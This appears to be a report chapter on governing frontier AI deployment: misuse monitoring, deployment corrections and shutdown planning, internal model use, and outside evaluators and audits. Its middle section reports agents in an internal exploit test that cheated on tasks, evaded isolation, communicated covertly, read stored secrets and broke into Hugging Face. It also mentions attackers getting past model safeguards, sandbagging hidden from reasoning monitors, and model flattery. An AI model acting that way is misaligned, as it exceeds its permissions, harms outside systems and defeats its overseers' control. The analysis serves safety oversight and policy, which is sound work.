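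The pretend searches first appeared in GPT-5.1 and were the only significant new misbehaviour that OpenAI knew of in ChatGPT over this period. The audit would have found them before release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour, which the researchers looked for in hindsight. The method might also have exposed GPT-4o's flattery if the audit or a grader had treated flattery as a fault.

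A forecast that was accurate at launch can go out of date. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during a single model's deployment than between successive models. OpenAI changed system prompts and other settings during these deployments, which may explain some of the variation. A developer that measures behaviour only when it launches a new model would miss these shifts in the rate.

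The study used only conversations from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out business customers, the API and OpenAI's coding agent, so the forecasts provide little evidence about some of the riskiest deployments. Agents are harder to simulate because each action depends on files and websites that may have changed, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead had a second model imitate the tools' responses. This model had access to the original session, the code and records of past responses, and it produced sessions that an AI judge could not tell from real ones.

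Outside researchers can't see a company's private conversations, but they can run a rougher version of the test on public ones. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection gathered in 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They were right about which of two models would behave better about 64% of the time. An auditor could use this method to question a developer's forecast that looked far too good, but not to settle a close case.

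### Misuse found by monitoring

Replaying ordinary conversations reveals little about attackers, who are rare and change their methods. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* explains that the company's investigators find attackers by following leads from automated detection, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. They work out what happened and, where the evidence allows, who was responsible. They then ban the accounts and use the findings to strengthen the company's safeguards.

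Anthropic detected suspicious activity in Claude Code in mid-September 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group got past Claude's safeguards and used the model against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a small number of them. Claude did 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign.

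Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it identified them. It notified affected organisations, worked with the authorities, and later expanded its detection systems and built better classifiers for malicious activity. Monitoring had revealed the operation only after some of the attacks had succeeded.

The threat has since spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic found the same way of working among every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. A threat model from early 2025 that assumed only well-funded states could run such campaigns would now be wrong, even if the AI model it covered had not changed.

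Some of these attackers worked faster than any investigation could. One went from first access to stealing data in bulk within hours. Ten days is a reasonable time to understand a large campaign, but only automatic blocking can stop a theft that takes hours. Investigators are still needed to find the patterns that automatic systems miss and to improve those systems.

Banning an account also can't undo what its owner has already built. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) describes a consultant in Mali who used Claude to build a system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic assessed that he was working with the state intelligence service. The finished system ran on local models, so it kept working after the ban.

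In other cases, investigators could see what someone was doing but not why. Anthropic reported five cases of people using its models in ways that could support developing biological weapons. The users were working scientists, and the company did not claim that they intended harm.

Only one case in the September report involved Fable or Mythos models, and it was a case of illicit distillation. That fits Anthropic's view that those models' stronger safeguards work. But Fable 5 came out only in June, so investigators had less than three months of use to examine. The report also can include only misuse that Anthropic detected.

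### From small restrictions to shutdown

A developer that finds a problem needs a way to act on it. O'Brien and colleagues call the available measures "deployment corrections" and divide them into five groups.

| Correction | What the developer can do | Effect on legitimate users |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block certain people or groups, or admit only approved ones | None, unless the developer blocks them by mistake or leaves them off the approved list |
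| Limit frequency | Cap the number of prompts, calls to other software, users or applications | Heavy users have to slow down |
| Restrict features | Filter answers, stop fine-tuning, reduce autonomy or shorten the text the model can process at once | Some tasks stop working |
| Restrict uses | Ban high-stakes applications, cut off tools or offer only narrower versions | Some products stop working |
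| Shut down | Withdraw the model, cut power to its servers, delete it, or bar its return until an independent review approves it | Everything built on the model stops working |

Developers can combine these measures, for example by restricting most users but keeping the model running for approved customers whose work is critical to safety. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a case in which even this is too risky, because attackers are defeating the model's filters faster than the company can repair them and could break into the approved customers' accounts. The company therefore withdraws the model from everyone.

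Some faults cause harm before staff can meet to decide on a response. O'Brien and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. For such failures, a developer can set an automatic trigger, such as suspending a model when users mark an unusually high share of its answers as bad. But a trigger that is too sensitive will interrupt the service unnecessarily, and staff will start to ignore the alarms. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend a low threshold for mild corrections, such as filtering, and a high one for shutdown.

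### Why shutdown becomes costly, and how to prepare for it

Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. Few customers depended on either. Withdrawing an established model can break the products other companies have built on it, which in some industries could lead to deaths. The developer also loses revenue, may lose customers to less cautious competitors, and could face legal claims if its contracts don't allow it to withdraw the service. These harms grow as more people rely on the model, so a developer may become more reluctant to withdraw it just as a fault could harm more people.

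Preparing for a shutdown can let a developer act on much weaker evidence of a fault, which usually means acting sooner. Suppose, using invented figures, that a suspected fault would cause $50 million of harm a day if it were real, and that a shutdown would cost the developer and its customers $10 million a day. Shutting down is worthwhile if the chance that the fault is real exceeds 20%. If customers have good backups and a shutdown costs only $1 million a day, the threshold falls to 2%.

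The calculation includes everyone's losses, but the developer bears much of the cost of a shutdown and often little of the harm from the fault. A developer deciding alone may therefore wait too long to withdraw the model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest regulation, industry standards or a shared insurance fund. The fund, like those in shipping, would cover part of a company's losses when it has to withdraw a model.

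They also recommend several preparations that a developer can make before anything goes wrong:

- agree on backups with customers, such as an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff;
- write contracts that permit restrictions and don't penalise the developer for an emergency interruption;
- keep a list of safety-critical customers to contact first;
- decide which findings trigger which corrections, and who may order them;
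- train staff to carry out the plan.

In one scenario, a model begins hijacking other users' requests in the middle of the night, and the leader of the security team shuts it down without waking the chief executive. The leader can do this only because the company has already granted that authority. The company also won't go back to an earlier model until it has checked that model for the same fault. OpenAI could restore the previous GPT-4o quickly because it knew that the update had introduced the fault. If a dangerous ability developed over several generations of models, the safe backup might be much older and far less useful, or might not involve AI at all.

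Customers need backups even if they trust the developer's judgement, because a government can also force the developer to withdraw a model, as happened with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Before a developer restores a model after a dangerous failure, O'Brien and colleagues want extensive testing, ideally involving outsiders, and a review of why the original assessment missed the problem.

### When an update needs a fresh assessment

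Shevlane and colleagues proposed that developers test any update that could increase risk before launching it, and repeat the whole assessment for large changes. They suggested measuring the size of a change by the amount of extra training or the improvement on important benchmarks. Neither measure reliably tracks changes in behaviour. For example, OpenAI made GPT-4o noticeably less flattering overnight with a new system prompt, which required no extra training.

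The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the EU Code requires a company to update its report to the AI Office when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its argument for why the risk is acceptable. The cause could be further training, new tools, a change in how people use the model, a serious incident, or a better testing method that casts doubt on earlier results. If the company is deliberately changing the model, it must finish a new assessment before it offers the changed version. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

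California's rule depends more on changes to the model. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one (Mayer Brown, 2025). Large developers must also review their safety frameworks every year and publish any material changes, with reasons, within 30 days (National Law Review). But *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) does not define "substantially modified" and leaves large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a change qualifies.

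Suppose researchers discover a prompting technique that makes an existing model much better at cyberattacks. SB 53 would not require a new transparency report, because the model hasn't changed, but the Code would require an updated assessment if the discovery undermined the company's case for accepting the risk. That makes the Code better suited to risks that emerge during use, although it depends on the company noticing the discovery and admitting that its earlier argument no longer holds.

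Small updates can fall outside both rules. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. Another developer could honestly decide that a similar change was neither substantial nor material. Repeating a full assessment for every adjustment would be impractical, but a developer could run a fixed set of automated behaviour tests on each one, including changes to the system prompt, and reassess the model fully if the results shifted.

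## Do models used only inside the company need the same assessment?

Most checks required by laws and company rules apply when a model reaches customers. By then, the developer's staff have usually worked with it for weeks or months. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it. An assessment finished just before release comes too late for that internal use, and a model that never leaves the company may not get one.

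Shevlane and colleagues suggested in 2023 that some internal deployments might need evaluation. In 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors* still described governance of internal deployment as apparently absent.

### How internal use changes the risk

Keeping a model inside the company removes most of the risk from malicious users. At the earlier example's rate of one would-be attacker per 100,000 users, a company with 3,000 employees would have an average of 0.03 would-be attackers.

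The risk that the model itself misbehaves doesn't shrink in the same way, because it depends on how much work the model does and what it can access. If 10,000 internal agents each take 1,000 steps, and one step in a million is harmful, the company should expect about ten harmful steps, however few people are in charge of the agents.

Internal agents can also reach more than customers' agents can. A customer's coding agent might damage that customer's files, but Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that an internal research agent may be able to read the company's private code, start training runs and call on other AI systems. It could therefore tamper with the tests, data or training of the next model. Delaney and colleagues warn that such sabotage could compound over time and be hard to detect. They also worry that a model or an employee could copy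 the weights out of the company, where none of the developer's safeguards would apply.

Employees are few, but each can do more damage than an ordinary user. Some work with "helpful-only" versions of a model, which comply with any request, and a foreign government has a strong reason to recruit someone with that access. The figure of 0.03 would-be attackers therefore probably understates the risk.

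Released models can also carry the risks of internal use. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), Charnock, Moreno and colleagues define an internally deployed model by the privileged work it does, such as writing training code or evaluating other models, whether or not customers can also use it. By that definition, an assessment of a public chat product doesn't cover the same model when it runs inside the company with wider permissions and fewer filters.

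### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models internally with ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes most of what followed to a research model that it never intended to release. The model was about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial OpenAI model that was also being tested. But OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and only a small number of staff used it.

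OpenAI ran the test without some of the safeguards on its public products, to measure the most the models could do. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without open internet access. But the agents found ways to exchange messages and get online, and some of them broke into Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
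| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to an ExploitGym run, and on-call responders advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of an internal service. OpenAI begins repairs |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
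| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement publicly |

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among those 198. OpenAI also found that earlier training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round obstacles in ways nobody intended. A threat model limited to hostile goals would have missed this risk, because the harm came from ordinary cheating by persistent, capable agents.

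Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. The counts are approximate, partly because the investigators had to rely on AI agents to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts.

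METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's response or its planned remedies, so the public account of the missed warnings comes mainly from OpenAI. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the agents had also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in August.

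OpenAI had three chances to recognise the problem before the break-in. The team that noticed the message board in May did not handle the outage in July, and the leaders of the July response did not understand what the communication between agents meant. The decision on 27 June is harder to explain by a lack of information, because responders knew that agents were using the message board and moving through the network, and still let the run continue. A written assessment could have specified in advance that such a finding meant stopping the test.

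### Safeguards OpenAI already had

After the incident, OpenAI checked whether the guardrails on its public products would have helped. Its filters would have flagged the model's work on ExploitGym as unsafe. In preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and surrounding software from its products made agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure outside the task. An automatic reviewer, which checks risky actions before the agent takes them, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI examined.

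OpenAI had reason to run the test without some guardrails. A filter that blocks cyberattacks would also block a test of how well a model can attack, and instructions to be careful might lower the model's score. But monitoring doesn't have to change what the model does. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says that its current system for reading models' chains of thought would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI had similar monitors on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests.

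That claim relies on hindsight, because OpenAI had improved its monitors' ability to spot this behaviour while investigating it. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and staff had already let the work continue after the alert on 27 June.

OpenAI's changes address both problems. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For models in Astra's class, the rule covers all tool use. After one of the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also isolated risky tests more strictly from the internet and other systems, and extended its alignment evaluations to models it uses only internally.

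OpenAI stopped all work with the research model and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In late August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. The company acknowledged significant costs and delays to its research.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning worked well in retrospect because these agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. It may work less well on newer models such as Astra, which could deliberately underperform without revealing it in their written reasoning. Isolation and permission limits don't depend on what a model's reasoning reveals, so they matter more as models get better at keeping such behavior out of it.

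Sabin reported that within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing. In Anthropic's cases, described earlier, a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet. The causes differed, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all allowed tests meant to reveal danger to put real systems at risk. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other guardrails.

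### What the rules ask about internal use

California's SB 53 doesn't count internal use as deployment but has separate rules for it. A large developer's framework must explain how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must review its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to use a model "extensively" inside the company. It must also send the state a summary of its internal-use assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule. New York's law has nearly the same provisions.

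These summaries are confidential, whereas the reports that accompany a release are public. Kwon and Casper also point out that the state receives only summaries, not the underlying test data, and cannot independently verify them. The statutes also don't define "extensively," which matters because a model used by few staff can still do a very large amount of work. Few people used OpenAI's research model, for example, but METR reports that the ExploitGym experiments launched tens of thousands of agents across several models.

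The position in the EU is less certain. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* interprets this to cover more than public release, including use in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that a company uses to run its public chat service might therefore be covered even if no customer can reach it directly.

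*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) treats the harder case of whether the Act covers research prototypes as an open question. One argument for including internal models is that the Act covers AI systems a company supplies for its own use in the EU, and under the Act a general-purpose model built into such a system should count as being on the market. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Much of the riskiest internal use seems to fit that description.

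The EU Code of Practice has requirements for the internal use of models within its scope. A company that signs it must describe how it uses a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and must protect against sabotage by insiders, including the models themselves. But Kwon and Casper found that the detailed report on a model is due only when the company places that model on the market. For a model used only internally, the regulator mainly gets the company's general framework.

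The companies' own frameworks also mention internal risks. According to Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic's February 2026 policy set a threshold for models with opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. Google DeepMind describes possible safeguards for internal deployments where a model might undermine human control. OpenAI wants its safeguards to withstand malicious insiders as well as misaligned models.

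Anthropic's August 2026 risk report assesses "Model 2", which the company doesn't plan to release but which staff were using heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its broad estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The company was also less confident in this assessment than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in what models could do. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic still concluded that it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report.

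### Where research ends and deployment begins

Developers can fairly object that a full assessment of every internal test would stall research. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates many exploratory model versions that it doesn't intend to release. A developer has to run a model to find out what it can do, so requiring test results before any internal use would forbid the tests. Kwon and Casper accept that a badly drawn line could burden legitimate research and discourage useful experiments.

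The objection is a strong reason not to assess every test separately, but a weaker reason not to assess each kind of work. Delaney and colleagues propose a new risk report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and would generally let the report focus on the most dangerous model. For routine tests, a developer could approve a standard set-up once and reuse it. The approval would cover what the agents can access, who monitors them, and which events require a halt. The developer would need a new assessment only when the model or the set-up changed enough to undermine the previous assessment.

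Internal models can change a great deal without any obvious moment for reassessment. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then trains further every day in February and gives new tools. Each change looks minor, but by March the system may be able to do much more than it could when the company assessed it. They suggest tying duties to what the system does, for example whether it does work the company relies on, has access to sensitive infrastructure, or runs with reduced safeguards. Regulators would have trouble checking such criteria from outside. A threshold based on the total computing power used to run a model would be easier to verify, but it might catch harmless systems and miss dangerous ones.

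Developers also worry that reporting on internal use would reveal trade secrets, or help attackers and misaligned models evade safeguards. Charnock and colleagues would limit public reports to general facts and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders. They want companies to report, for instance, how long their models work without human steering and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Outside reviewers can find problems that staff miss. A METR researcher who spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security discovered several new vulnerabilities.

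### Keeping the strongest models inside

Some people at the leading companies now wonder whether their models should be used only internally. In November 2026, Mills, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest models could be safely released, citing more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates. One option under discussion is to keep future frontier models inside the companies and offer the public only products built with them, for example in science or business. Others want the companies to stop training new models entirely.

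Keeping a model inside the company denies most criminals the chance to misuse it and lets the developer shut down every copy without cutting off customers. If nobody has safeguards good enough for a public release, withholding the model is the cautious choice, as it was with Mythos Preview.

But the Hugging Face incident involved a model that OpenAI was already withholding. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility starts in training and includes its own use of its models. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. In these replies, neither company committed to a particular test that a model must pass before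 staff can use it widely.

A model that is never released would also get less scrutiny. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, but few outsiders could notice a fault in a model that only employees use. Such a model could still affect the public, because companies use internal models to write code and generate training data for the models they sell. A hidden flaw could pass into a product whose release assessment covers only the finished model.

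Companies may also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Delaney and colleagues expect developers to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, since releasing them would help competitors. The gap between internal and public models would then widen, increasing the advantage of the few companies that have the internal models. A company could truthfully cite safety as a reason for withholding such a model while using it to build the next one faster. To judge whether safety was the main reason, outsiders would need to see how the company assessed and restricted its own use of the model.

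## Who sees the assessment before release, and what can they do about it?

Shevlane and colleagues proposed in 2023 that developers share their deployment risk assessments with auditors, researchers, regulators or the public before release and invite criticism. Each assessment would include the test results and the developer's reasons for considering the deployment safe. Reviewers could then dispute a test, or accept every test and still argue that the results don't show the deployment is safe.

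The same paper describes three other forms of transparency. In scientific reporting, developers present their findings so that other researchers can build on them, as when early findings of gender and racial bias in models led to a new field of fairness research. Demonstrations show policymakers, company leaders or the public what a model can do, for example in a video. Incident reporting passes worrying results on to other developers and regulators. All three can still be useful long after a launch, but criticism of an assessment can affect the release decision only if it arrives before the launch.

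Shevlane and colleagues suggested that policymakers could require outside audits of highly capable models and of the developers' own risk assessments. They added that in a mature system, a risky training run might need the approval of an auditor or regulator.

### What experts expected to work

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 76 experts on 27 measures that developers could take. The experts rated how well each measure would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, and harmful bias. The table gives the lowest and highest levels of agreement across the four risks.

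| Measure | Experts who agreed it would reduce the risk |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessments before deployment | 70–86% |
| Outside audits of the model before deployment | 62–87% |
| Outside review of how the company tests for dangerous capabilities | 63–83% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Red lines, set by a third party, that halt development or deployment | 51–78% |

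Experts also chose the measures in the top three rows most often when they put together their preferred combinations. Their order in the table means little, because a random sample of 76 people would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Support was somewhat weaker for red lines, the only measure in the table that would stop a release automatically.

The survey records experts' opinions rather than results, and only six of the experts (7.9%) worked in industry. Uuk and colleagues also acknowledge that the ratings are based on the assumption that the law would require each measure, companies would carry it out well, and competent regulators would oversee it. Most of developers' 2026 arrangements were voluntary, so the survey is better evidence for outside review in general than for those arrangements.

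The next table summarises who sees what at present.

| Audience | What it sees | When | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | System cards, transparency reports and edited risk reports | At release or later | Criticise, or use another product |
| Outside evaluators | Models and internal documents, as agreed with the company | Before, during or after release | Advise the company and publish, subject to redactions |
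| EU AI Office | A detailed report on the model | When it goes on the market | Enforce the AI Act |
| UK AI Security Institute | The model, if the developer agrees | Usually before release | Advise the developer and publish |
| US government | The model, if the developer agrees | Up to 30 days before its first release to selected partners | Nothing binding under the testing programme, but it has used export controls |

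### What the public can check

Developers normally publish a system card when they release the model it describes, and California's SB 53 allows the same timing for transparency reports. Public criticism therefore comes too late to affect the decision to release that model, though it can lead to a correction or influence the next one.

A correction can come months after a model's release. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, and its weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR (2026) published its review on 8 May and found the evidence inadequate. Part of Anthropic's case was a survey of its staff, which METR criticised for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and it overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI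 research well before fully automating it.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because more evidence had become available since the release. METR's own tests had found the model incapable of such research in key areas, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of them. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the original report, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. The model was therefore on the market for about three months with a published risk case that its outside reviewer considered too weak.

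A company's public assessment can also differ from the version its reviewers read. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

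Both versions can be true, but they give readers different impressions of how close the company was to a limit. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A member of the public who read only the August report could not have weighed that disagreement properly.

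### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to work mostly at a distance from the developer, which controlled what they published. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts at the time. They required evaluators to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing their work and to keep anything an unreleased model produced confidential. OpenAI said it reviewed the work to protect confidential information and check accuracy, and that payment never depended on the results. But an evaluator that found a serious problem in an unreleased model could warn only OpenAI unless it had OpenAI's permission to warn others.

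Outside evaluators gained more access in 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. Except where METR noted otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees what it called employee-like access. They work in its offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings but can't veto METR's conclusions. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company can't publish everything that bears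 on safety because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Anthropic therefore lets evaluators see the information and publish their evidence and conclusions. It wants these evaluators to have technical expertise and no shares in the company. It is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

The arrangement had its first major test three weeks later, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at the company. The report states its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that might help its rivals progress faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it, and used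 that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

That right matters because readers at least know where the gaps are. But they still can't check the argument, and METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators working temporarily inside the company.

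| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert oversight, whether training encourages this, and whether their reasoning would reveal it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed scope |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; no payment |
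| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to help monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out common protocols for all four, including conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives more detail on its individual agreement, under which OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for further access. Transluce may publish which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to redact non-public information.

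Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. This is a serious restriction because the break-in at Hugging Face came mainly from a model OpenAI never intended to release. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so unpublished results could still reach people with authority over the company.

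Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI bars OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

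Critics compared the pilot with Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the pilot appeared much more restrictive than employee-level access. Transluce does not consider its own access comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors and their research questions but concluded that the pilot did not meet Altman's commitment. He also thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling a different, possibly weaker promise it had made to the White House.

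Advocates of putting evaluators inside the company want them involved earlier, as well as given more access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development. Such tests also reveal little about the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to an alert. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do the work. But the incident supports its argument, because OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs for weeks and an outsider reading the same alerts might have objected sooner.

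### From evaluators to auditors

An evaluator can investigate whatever it and the company agree on, while an auditor normally checks the company against a standard set by someone else, which makes it harder for the company to choose a convenient question.

California began building a system of independent AI assessment on 9 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency will designate and regulate "independent verification organizations" with the expertise to evaluate risks from AI systems. AB 1405 requires the same agency to create a register of AI auditors, who must remain objective and independent of the companies they assess. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for verification organisations. Illinois's requirement for independent audits takes effect at about the same time.

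The federal plan is faster but voluntary. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors will be in place before the standards exist. The value of the audits will depend largely on whether the standards are specific enough for a company to fail them.

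### Governments in Europe

The EU's AI Office can enforce the AI Act against a developer, but the Code of Practice doesn't require the developer to send it a detailed report until the model goes on the market. The UK's AISI has typically tested models before release but can't order a developer to do anything. Its findings can still change a product, as when OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks AISI had reported in GPT-5.6 Sol. For that to happen, the developer has to provide the model early enough, which became uncertain in September 2026 because of a decision in Washington.

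### The American framework

The US government has come closest to approving individual releases, although Congress has passed no law for that purpose. A Biden-era executive order required frontier developers to share safety test results with the government, but Trump rescinded it within hours of returning to office in January 2025 (Loesel, 2026, *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*).

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Under the order, as Reddy explains in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, national security agencies build a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities, and developers may voluntarily ask whether an unreleased model qualifies. If it does, the government asks for up to 30 days' access before the developer releases the model to "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure. The order states that it does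 not authorise mandatory licensing.

On 12 June, after learning of a jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had found, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Both models returned on 1 July. Fable 5 was already public, so this was not a review before release, but it showed other developers what the government could do if it objected to a model.

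On 26 June, two weeks after the controls took effect, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it began with a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says the federal government vetted these partners. Altman called the limited launch "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had planned to open access to everyone. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites an 8 July Axios report that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

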